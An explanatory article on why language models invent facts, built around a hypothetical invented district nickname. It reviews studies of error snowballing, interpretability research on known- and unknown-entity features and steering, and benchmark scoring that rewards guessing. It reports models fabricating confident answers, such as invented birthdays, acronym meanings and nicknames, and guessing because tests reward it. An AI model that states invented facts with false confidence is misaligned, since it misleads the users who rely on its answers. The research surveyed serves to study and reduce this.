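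Across the three sets, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false justifications as false when shown them in a new session, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference to the errors. Overall accuracy was only 16.6% for GPT-4 and 39.87% for ChatGPT, but these scores are not a good guide to how often the models err in general. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, either "yes" or "no", so a model that leaned towards the other answer would get nearly all of them wrong.

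The models did much better when told to think step by step before answering. They got every senator question right and at most 10% of the prime-number questions wrong. But a model can't work out an arbitrary nickname the way it can work out whether a number is prime. Unlike with 13 × 745, it may also have no information with which to reject the brickworks.

#### Later evidence for and against

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in long answers on open topics. In the smallest Qwen3 model in this comparison, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In the largest, with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. To avoid simply comparing easy topics with hard ones, he also checked answers that contained both kinds of claim, and the effect remained.

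Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models, meaning that an unsupported claim raises the chance of another by a larger proportion. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. After an unsupported claim, the rates work out to roughly 80% and 50%, so the largest model was still less likely to add a second unsupported claim.

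He also found that a model's uncertainty jumps at the first unsupported claim and halves in less than one token, while its disagreement with a stronger reference model takes three to five tokens to halve. This matches the constructed example, where the model hesitates over "Kilns" and then writes "brickworks" with little uncertainty. When he damped the choices on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, later unsupported claims fell by 35% to 74%. That is good evidence that the effect is causal, though the method requires running the stronger model alongside. Another model with web search judged the claims, no human spot-checked its judgments, and the tests did not cover conversations.

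A different experiment found almost no snowballing. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies, falsified the opening sentence of each, and let the model continue from there. For Harrison Ford, they changed the birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.01% to 91.50%, and the text after the opening was slightly more accurate overall than in the unaltered versions.

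Accuracy fell as the biographies grew longer, from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to the model running out of reliable facts. Accuracy fell less when the model wrote on several topics instead of one.

The results may differ because they involve different kinds of error. A wrong birthday for Ford has no bearing on which films he made, and GPT-4o has plenty of true information about him. A false factorisation, by contrast, serves only to support a false "No". "After the old brickworks" is more like the factorisation, because it serves to explain the name. The model also has no reliable facts about Lower Quarry to draw on. One false name might therefore lead to a false origin story without making the rest of a long answer about Tarnwick any worse.

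### Questions that take the nickname for granted

The question "Does Lower Quarry have a nickname?" can be answered with a plain "no", whereas "What do locals call Lower Quarry?" presupposes that there is one. Jung and Gonen compared these two kinds of question by asking models whether their invented terms and named things existed, and also what they meant and when and where they arose. The table below shows the percentage of replies that did not abstain. The bottom row is the simple average of the six models, all small and freely downloadable.

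| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

All six models fabricated more when asked about meaning than about existence. Gemma 3 raises both averages, but without it they are still about 23% for meaning and 10% for existence. This gives users some reason to ask whether a nickname exists before asking what it is.

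Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, because questions about date and place also assume that the thing exists, yet Llama fabricated less on those than on the existence question. Jung and Gonen suggest that the number of reasonable-sounding answers also matters. A question about meaning has far more of these than a question about a date. The nickname question has both weaknesses, since it assumes the nickname exists and nearly any noun could answer it.

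#### Asking where a name comes from

The questions closest to "Why is it called that?" are about etymology, such as "Why was the name 'X' chosen for this concept?" Jung and Gonen asked models these questions about invented medical, scientific and legal terms. The models fabricated more than they did on dates and places, which the researchers again link to the wide range of possible answers. Technical terms are an imperfect stand-in for nicknames, because an invented term may contain a real Greek or Latin root that a model can correctly identify. "The Kilns" has an obvious literal meaning, but it gives no information about which kilns, or whether there were any.

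Researchers used a program to make up an event, the "Delta Air train crash," and asked Gemma 3 where it had happened. The model placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York. It also supplied a second name without being asked for one, replying that the crash was "also known as" the North Tarrytown train disaster.

#### Gemini and the reasoning models

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, fabricated in 2.83% of questions about whether an invented technical term existed and in 35.00% of questions about what it meant. But for events, works and other named things, the rates were 29.33% and 28.59%. A nickname is more like a named thing than a technical term, so first asking Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the nickname existed might not have helped with Lower Quarry.

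Other models did show the gap for named things. It was widest in GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. At its low reasoning setting, it fabricated answers to 4.68% of existence questions and 61.51% of meaning questions. With more reasoning, the second figure fell to 57.70%, but the model often ran out of space before finishing, and the researchers counted only completed answers.

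#### What counts as a fabrication here

Jung and Gonen count every reply that does not abstain as a hallucination. That is reasonable when the thing asked about doesn't exist, but it treats a one-line guess the same as a detailed false history. They also define abstention broadly, including replies that ask for context or guess at a meaning from the parts of a word. When they checked 64 abstentions by hand, they found false or non-existent information in 11 of them.

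These tests resemble the second step of the Lower Quarry exchange more closely than the first, because their questions already contain the invented name, as "Why do they call it the Kilns?" does. The question in the first step, "What do locals call Lower Quarry?", contains only the district's name, so the model has to make up the nickname itself.

#### Invented businesses in real cities

Bang and colleagues used language models to invent businesses in 90 real cities, along with events and product brands, and discarded any name that turned up in a web search. One question asked for information on a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse. The paper's example of a bad answer praises the shop's "unique collections", which anyone could say about a bookshop without having heard of it.

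Llama-3.1-405B accepted 2.28% of these invented things as real, while GPT-4o accepted 18.74% and Mistral-7B accepted 77.98%. But Llama also declined to answer 56.77% of questions whose answers were in Wikipedia, compared with 4.13% for GPT-4o. These models are now old. Another language model judged the replies, though it agreed with human assessors on about 95% of a sample.

The models accepted invented scientific names far more often. GPT-4o accepted 82.10% of the made-up plants and 91.42% of the made-up bacteria, probably because a two-part Latin name follows a strict pattern and suggests what kind of description should come next. A Claude model described the non-existent "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that it could confidently provide little else. District nicknames follow looser patterns, so these figures probably overstate the problem for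 a place like Lower Quarry.

Bang and colleagues also grouped the places by how often books mention them, but their main text reports the least fabrication for places with a middling number of mentions, while their appendix reports the most. Their explanation fits the appendix. They suggest that models may have enough information about famous places and detect when they have little about obscure ones, but misjudge how much they have about places in between. If so, a model might answer more cautiously about an obscure town such as Tarnwick than about a moderately well-known one. However, Chen and colleagues found more fabrication for less visited neighbourhoods in their restaurant study, where the models had to supply the names themselves.

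## How a model registers that it does not recognise a name

If a chatbot declines to give a nickname for Lower Quarry but answers "the Big Apple" for New York, the model's internal activity must differ between names it has learned about and names it hasn't. Researchers have found such a difference in several language models. It leads some models to abstain but barely affects the replies of others.

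### Splitting a model's activity into parts

For every token it reads, a model computes a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. A single number rarely means anything to a researcher, because the model uses it for many unrelated purposes. To make the list readable, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that rewrites the list as the sum of a few parts from a catalogue of thousands. They call the parts features, and label each one by looking at the texts in which it is active. One feature might be active in text about basketball and another in apologies. For one token,

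$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

where $x$ is the model's list of numbers, $d_j$ is the fixed pattern that belongs to feature $j$, $a_j$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder is "sparse" because $a_j$ is zero for almost every feature.

A feature could be active whenever a model abstains and still do nothing to cause it. To find out, researchers use steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to the list, or taking it away, while the model runs:

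$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added pattern. If adding the pattern makes the model decline questions it would otherwise have answered, the feature probably helps cause abstention.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two small downloadable models from Google, then repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took 7,904 cities, 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films and 8,448 songs from the open database Wikidata and tested each model on facts recorded there. For a city, the facts were its country, population, elevation and coordinates. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got none, and dropped the rest. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, since a model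 can correctly guess a fact about a name it does not know.

They then looked at which features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's score for unknown names is

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of names in that group on which the feature is active. To take made-up figures, a feature active on 70% of unknown cities and 5% of known ones would score 0.65 for cities. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, so a feature that worked only for basketball players could not come first. They found the best feature for known names in the same way.

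In Gemma 2 2B, "San Francisco" activated the known-name feature, while "Anthon", in a sentence calling it a city, activated the unknown-name feature. Likewise, "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature and "20 Angry Men" the unknown-name feature. In all three models, the features had close to zero correlation with how predictable the words were, so they did not simply track predictability.

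As a further check, the researchers tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of new songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| the unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features give some indication of whether a model recognises a name, but they miss many cases. In both Gemma models, the unknown-name feature stayed inactive on almost half of the new songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons, which would explain some of these misses.

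### What steering changed

The features came from the base models. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the chat versions used them to determine when to abstain. They asked 100 questions about unknown names, and Gemma 2 2B declined to answer some without any intervention. The model declined almost all of them, for every type of name, when the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature. When they removed the feature's pattern from the model's weights, it declined far fewer.

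Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect. It reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama, although it did make Gemma fabricate an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player whom the unsteered model had declined to discuss. The evidence that an "unknown" signal causes abstention is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a "known" signal causes fabrication.

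The steering was also strong, about twice the size of the model's own activity at that point, and the results were erratic. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a little-known player, was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 300 it declined to answer, but at 500 it began describing him as a professional soccer player. Steering this strong may produce behaviour that would never occur without it.

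Ferrando and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. Heads that fetch facts about a name attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names. In Gemma 2 9B, though, the top feature did this significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons. If the effect carries over to Lower Quarry, the model would draw less on the district's name as a whole, and general associations, such as the one between quarries and kilns, might matter more. This is an inference, because the study included no districts or nicknames.

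A model can have such a signal without its answers reflecting it. The researchers asked Gemma, "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, and told it to answer yes or no. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. In a related chat model, Gemma 2B, they found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature's activity would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time. This comparison included only questions the model had tried to answer. The feature is also active in news text such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation."

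### A refusal that recognition switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others. They then altered the real model's internal activity to test whether it behaved as the tracing predicted.

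One of their test names was Michael Batkin, which the model does not recognise. When they gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The tracing suggests how the second reply came about. Features that are active in any exchange between a user and an assistant switch on a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. An unfamiliar name strengthens this default. Features that respond to the topic of sport push the model towards naming a sport, but for Batkin they are too weak to override the default.

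If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to him activate a group of "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". On this account, a model declines to answer unless it recognises something, and it fabricates an answer when that refusal fails.

Steering mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The steering also had to be strong relative to the model's normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They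 chose cases where the method worked, and estimate that it gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

#### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

The mechanism goes wrong when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

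Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressed the refusal. When the researchers damped these features heavily enough, the model declined to answer. This is good evidence that recognising Karpathy's name contributed to the false answer, but it comes from a single question.

### A signal that has little effect

Later work confirms that models carry these signals but shows that they do not always decline to answer when a name is unfamiliar. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a 2026 study of the Polish-centred Bielik models, found a strong internal signal of familiarity even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Yet the models almost never declined to answer. The researchers counted two refusals, both from the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters.

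Under the same instructions, Google's Gemma-4-12B did decline selectively. It declined on all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 real but obscure ones, compared with 7 of 42 well-known ones. So the instructions allowed declining, and the difference must come from the models. Post-training is a likely cause, since developers differ in how much they reward a model for answering "I don't know".

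The Gemma figures also show that the signal reflects whether the model recognises a name, not whether the person exists. Gemma refused to answer questions about obscure athletes and invented ones at similar rates, and the study's internal measure scored the two groups similarly. So a model's refusal to give a nickname for Lower Quarry is not evidence that the district lacks one.

Familiarity also doesn't guarantee that what the model learned is true. *Entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum to Ferrando and colleagues' work, reports that the model, working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering also worked on that false belief.

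*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 autoencoder features for ones that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Only one feature had a causal effect on refusal, by promoting the opening word "As", presumably as in "As an AI". No feature marked wrong answers in general, and the strongest candidates reflected the topic or the phrasing. This fits the idea that models fabricate when a refusal fails to start. It also suggests that a tool looking for a "fabrication signal" inside such a model might find nothing, although a different autoencoder might have split the model's activity differently.

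### Models that decline and models that never do

A model's replies alone are enough to measure how often it abstains on unfamiliar names. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested 36 models on 4,685 people, companies, software tools, papers and other subjects. They gave each model a name with a short description, asked what it knew, and told it to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the name. A name's NameRank score is the share of models that stated at least one specific, correct fact that the description did not reveal.

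Some models often replied "unknown". The others, which Li and Shi call "fluent hallucinators", always produced a confident-looking biography. Of the replies that were not refusals, 84,518 showed real recognition. The other 43,831, about a third, gave no specific fact that the judge, another language model, could confirm, though some of these may only have reworded the description rather than invented anything.

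In a smaller test with 258 news events, models sometimes answered without showing any recognition of the event. For the tenth of events with the fewest Wikipedia readers, the models showed recognition in 61% of replies, declined to answer in 12%, and answered without showing recognition in the other 27%. For the most-read tenth, that last share was only about 4%. The models declined more often on obscure events, but not nearly often enough to make up for what they didn't know.

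#### Invented people

Li and Shi also tried 45 invented names. Leading models nearly always declined to answer or did not claim to recognise the name, while the smaller downloadable models more often invented fluent answers. In a separate test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to say which of two subjects they knew more about, with "neither" as an option. In 684 comparisons between an invented subject and one the model knew, the models chose the invented subject only once.

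*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports a less reassuring result, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claiming to recognise a specific person behind 14% to 20% of made-up names. One possible reason for the gap is that an invented name is easier to detect as unfamiliar when it appears beside a familiar one. A chatbot has no such comparison when a user asks about only one district.

None of these tests can show why a commercial model declines. A default refusal like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku would produce such replies, but another mechanism might too. Outside researchers cannot look for the features in GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the developers don't release the weights. The internal evidence comes from small downloadable models and one commercial model from 2024. The researchers in these studies did not ask the models what residents call a district.

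### An unknown district in a famous city

The Karpathy case suggests that a familiar place name could lead a model to invent an answer to a local question. Suppose the fictional Lower Quarry were in Birmingham instead of Tarnwick, and a user asked, "What do locals call Lower Quarry in Birmingham?" Birmingham appears often in training data, so recognising it might suppress the model's refusal even though the model has no information about Lower Quarry. If the question named Tarnwick instead, both names would be unfamiliar and the model might still refuse. This is an inference from questions about people, and no study described here has tested it.

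*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) gives a partly similar example. The prompt describes Elon Ganor, the correct answer, in terms such as "technology entrepreneur", but the model concentrates its probability on the far more famous Elon Musk. A model asked about an obscure part of Birmingham might similarly give the real nickname of a better-known part.

Some evidence on local facts is at least compatible with the idea. In Gao and colleagues' test on American counties, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered nearly all the non-numerical questions and got more than half of them wrong. Both models come from the same company as Haiku. If they also refuse by default, something overrode that default almost every time. The familiar names in the questions could be the reason, but so could a difference in training between Haiku and the later models.

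The opposite could also be true, because a model trained on a lot of text about Birmingham may have learned the names of most of its districts, so "Lower Quarry" might stand out as unfamiliar. For Tarnwick, the model has no list of districts to compare the name with.

An experiment could settle this for a particular model. Researchers would need a downloadable model that sometimes abstains, such as Gemma-4-12B, since a model that never abstains would show no change. They would make up district names and place each one in a famous city, an obscure real town and an invented town, keeping the rest of the question the same. For each version, they would record how often the model abstained and how active its known-name and unknown-name features were on the district and town names.

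A higher rate of fabrication for famous cities would not prove that recognising the city suppresses refusals, because a famous city also gives the model more real nicknames to borrow. To test this, the researchers would have to weaken the known-name feature on the city's name alone and, for comparison, weaken a random feature by the same amount. If the model declined to answer more often only when they weakened the known-name feature, that would show that recognising the city had been suppressing refusals.

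## Why training favours an answer over "I don't know"

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to reply "I don't know" when asked about an unfamiliar district. The second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that they often unintentionally teach it to guess instead. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. The student does best by writing something plausible, and the researchers think most tests of language models reward guessing in the same way.

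### One point or nothing

Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a district's real nickname. If it guesses, its average score over many such questions is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If it abstains, it scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

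Kalai and colleagues prove this for any test with such scoring. One of the possible answers must be right, so at least one has a chance above zero, and giving it raises the model's expected score. The proof doesn't cover Lower Quarry, where no name would be right. But a wrong name there would score no worse than "I don't know", so a model that can't distinguish such districts from the rest still does best by always giving a name.

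Developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model, and may also use the same scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning. If a model attempts one nickname question ten times during training and gives two correct names, seven wrong ones and one "I don't know", the reward makes the correct names more likely. "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong name, so the model isn't encouraged to abstain next time.

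Kalai and colleagues checked ten tests used in prominent model rankings. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only a little.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to the preprint, show how this scoring can favour the less reliable model. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA:

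| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini abstained on just 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its earlier score was lower because it abstained more, rather than because it knew less.

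### A penalty for wrong answers

The researchers propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, $t$, and that the test should deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, so the nickname guess has an expected score of

$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.2$$

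and the model does better to abstain. (The preprint prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version.)

The penalty makes answering worthwhile only above the threshold. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. Both sides contain $-pt$, which cancels and leaves $p > t$.

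The table compares the 20% guess with an answer that has an 80% chance of being right. Abstaining scores 0 in every row.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 20% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving $t$ points for abstaining and none for an error. At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, a model whose guess has an expected score of 0.2 would do better to abstain and get 0.75.

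Examiners have long used such penalties, including in some Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also used them to measure hallucination, but mostly without telling the model the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the question to state it, because the right penalty depends on the situation. An invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than an invented weight limit for a lift. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that often declines to answer will score higher under some penalties and one that guesses more will score higher under others, so nobody can say which is better overall.

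### Does the scoring explain the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue, in a summary on OpenAI's website, that learning more won't make models always right, because some questions have no available answer. A nickname that nobody ever wrote down is one example. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

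Researchers have already built many tests specifically for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers pay more attention to the main rankings, where a model that abstains loses points on almost every test. They therefore want the main tests to change.

It is less clear whether the scoring caused the behaviour. Models compete on the same public tests, yet some abstain far more than others, even when they come from the same company, as GPT-5-mini and o4-mini do. The rankings may push developers towards models that guess, but developers can evidently resist. Kalai and colleagues infer the effect from how public tests work, not from records of how developers trained particular models. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, so they are not neutral about whether the fault lies with public tests or with developers' choices.

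Their main experiment supports a narrower claim, that a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a safeguard that reduces errors. They tested a simple one on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4 and from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro.

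When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score. Grok 4's score rose from 0.22 to 0.26 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. When there was no penalty, the researchers told the models always to answer and used the second attempt to pick the better of two replies, which also helped slightly. The experiment shows that scoring can determine whether a safeguard looks worth adopting. The researchers didn't train a model under the new scoring, so they haven't shown that such training would reduce fabrication.

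Scoring may not be the only cause. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on new facts first lowered a model's hallucination rate, then raised it.

The researchers acknowledge a practical weakness in the proposal. Users rarely say how confident they want a chatbot to be. Someone who asks what locals call Lower Quarry doesn't mention a three-point penalty for a wrong name. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't.

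### Why the answer sounds certain

The scoring explains why a model would give a name, but not why it writes "Locals call it the Kilns" instead of "Possibly the Kilns, but I'm guessing". Both replies would probably get the same mark on a short-answer test, since the marker is looking for the name.

Vague answers do lose points. Kalai and colleagues point out that a bluffing student writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". The vague answer is more likely to be true, but it won't count as correct if the question asks for a date. Similarly, "a name connected with quarrying" would earn nothing on a nickname test, even if accurate. The tests therefore favour a specific name, which readers may take as a sign of knowledge.

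Tests that judge a whole reply may reward a confident style more directly. WildBench, the only one of the ten tests that gives some credit for abstaining, has language models mark replies to real users' messages out of ten. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. So "I don't know of a nickname" could score lower than an invented answer such as "the Kilns, after the old brickworks". Kalai and colleagues base this conclusion on the instructions, not on measured scores. They also cite evidence that language models acting as markers sometimes accept wrong answers to maths problems when the answers are long. Adding a story about a brickworks might similarly make a marker more likely to accept a false nickname.

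Developers can change a model's style. Kalai and colleagues say, for example, that a single test could discourage the habit of starting replies with "Certainly", because the opening word has little effect on other scores. Admitting doubt while still giving an answer should affect scores almost as little, at least on short-answer tests. If so, the scoring of those tests can't be the only reason models sound so sure. The people and models that rate replies during post-training may give direct ones higher ratings, but Kalai and colleagues don't test this.

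Even without such a preference, a model would word a guess like "the Kilns" as plainly as it words "the Big Apple".

In a test from November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB, the abbreviation of the Production Guild of Great Britain, stands for. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it "most commonly stands for" an investment fund listed in New York. GPT-5 sounded more careful, noting that the letters can mean different things depending on context, but then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. GPT-5 hedged on which meaning the user wanted without raising the possibility that this one didn't exist. A chatbot that wrote "Locals have several names for Lower Quarry, but the most common is the Kilns" would have the same fault.

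### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A chatbot can also say how sure it is, for example by putting "90% confident" after an answer. The model generates this figure as text, just as it generates the answer, and the figure need not match the probabilities the model used to choose the answer's words. The figure is useful only if answers marked "90%" are right about 90% of the time.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, called calibration error. According to Kalai and colleagues, most models had a calibration error above 70% on it in mid-2025. A model that claimed 90% confidence in every answer and got 15% right would have an error of 75 percentage points. The questions were exceptionally hard, and every accuracy score reported at the time was below 30%, so the gap may have been much smaller on ordinary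 questions.

A model can have a small calibration error and still fabricate often. For example, a model that invented every nickname and marked each one "0% confident" would have no calibration error. Kalai and colleagues add that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so it may be better for the model to withhold low-confidence answers.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers is a stricter test, because the model has to act on its confidence. In the experiment with the four leading models, the researchers also tried penalties of 3 and 9 points, which make answering worthwhile only above 75% and 90% confidence. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a 3-point penalty means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models nearly always abstained more when the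 threshold rose, so their confidence tracked their accuracy to some extent, but it was too high.

A model can invent an answer even when told to answer only if it knows. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### A test that counts wrong answers separately

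Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short, exact answer.

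The models answer without web search or other tools. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident and to treat abstaining as better than being wrong. Another language model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, while "28.0" is incorrect.

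If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is positive only if a model gives more correct answers than wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions.

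When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, GPT-5 (high) tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5 (high) failed on 61% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 81% of those, or about 49% of the whole test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. It accepted that unsuccessful attempts can be useful in work such as coding, but argued that a model should never make up facts.

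### Current models and what the scores leave out

By 1 November 2026, the lowest hallucination rate was far below GPT-5's 81%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Argon (High) at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (High) at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. The lowest rate when the benchmark launched was 26%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, so going from 81% to 4% means comparing a poor result from one company with the best result from another.

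The two figures also come from different versions of the test, and Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, then added new ones and corrected others. It also changed the model that marks the answers. Most models get a lower net score on the new version.

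A model can have a low hallucination rate because it often declines to answer or because it knows the answers. The table compares three models from the launch with two from November 2026. Artificial Analysis published at least two of the figures in each row, and the others follow from its formulas. Because of rounding, some rows don't add up exactly.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
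|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the 36 models at the launch. It mostly abstained, but when it did answer, it gave more wrong answers than correct ones. A model that never answered would have had a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth.

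Gemini 4 Argon must also have abstained often. It was not among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, it got no more than about 48% of the questions right and gave a partial answer or none to roughly half.

Current models differ greatly in what they do when they lack an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in November 2026, but on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon did so about one time in nine. A user who cares more about avoiding false answers than about getting the most correct ones might choose Gemini.

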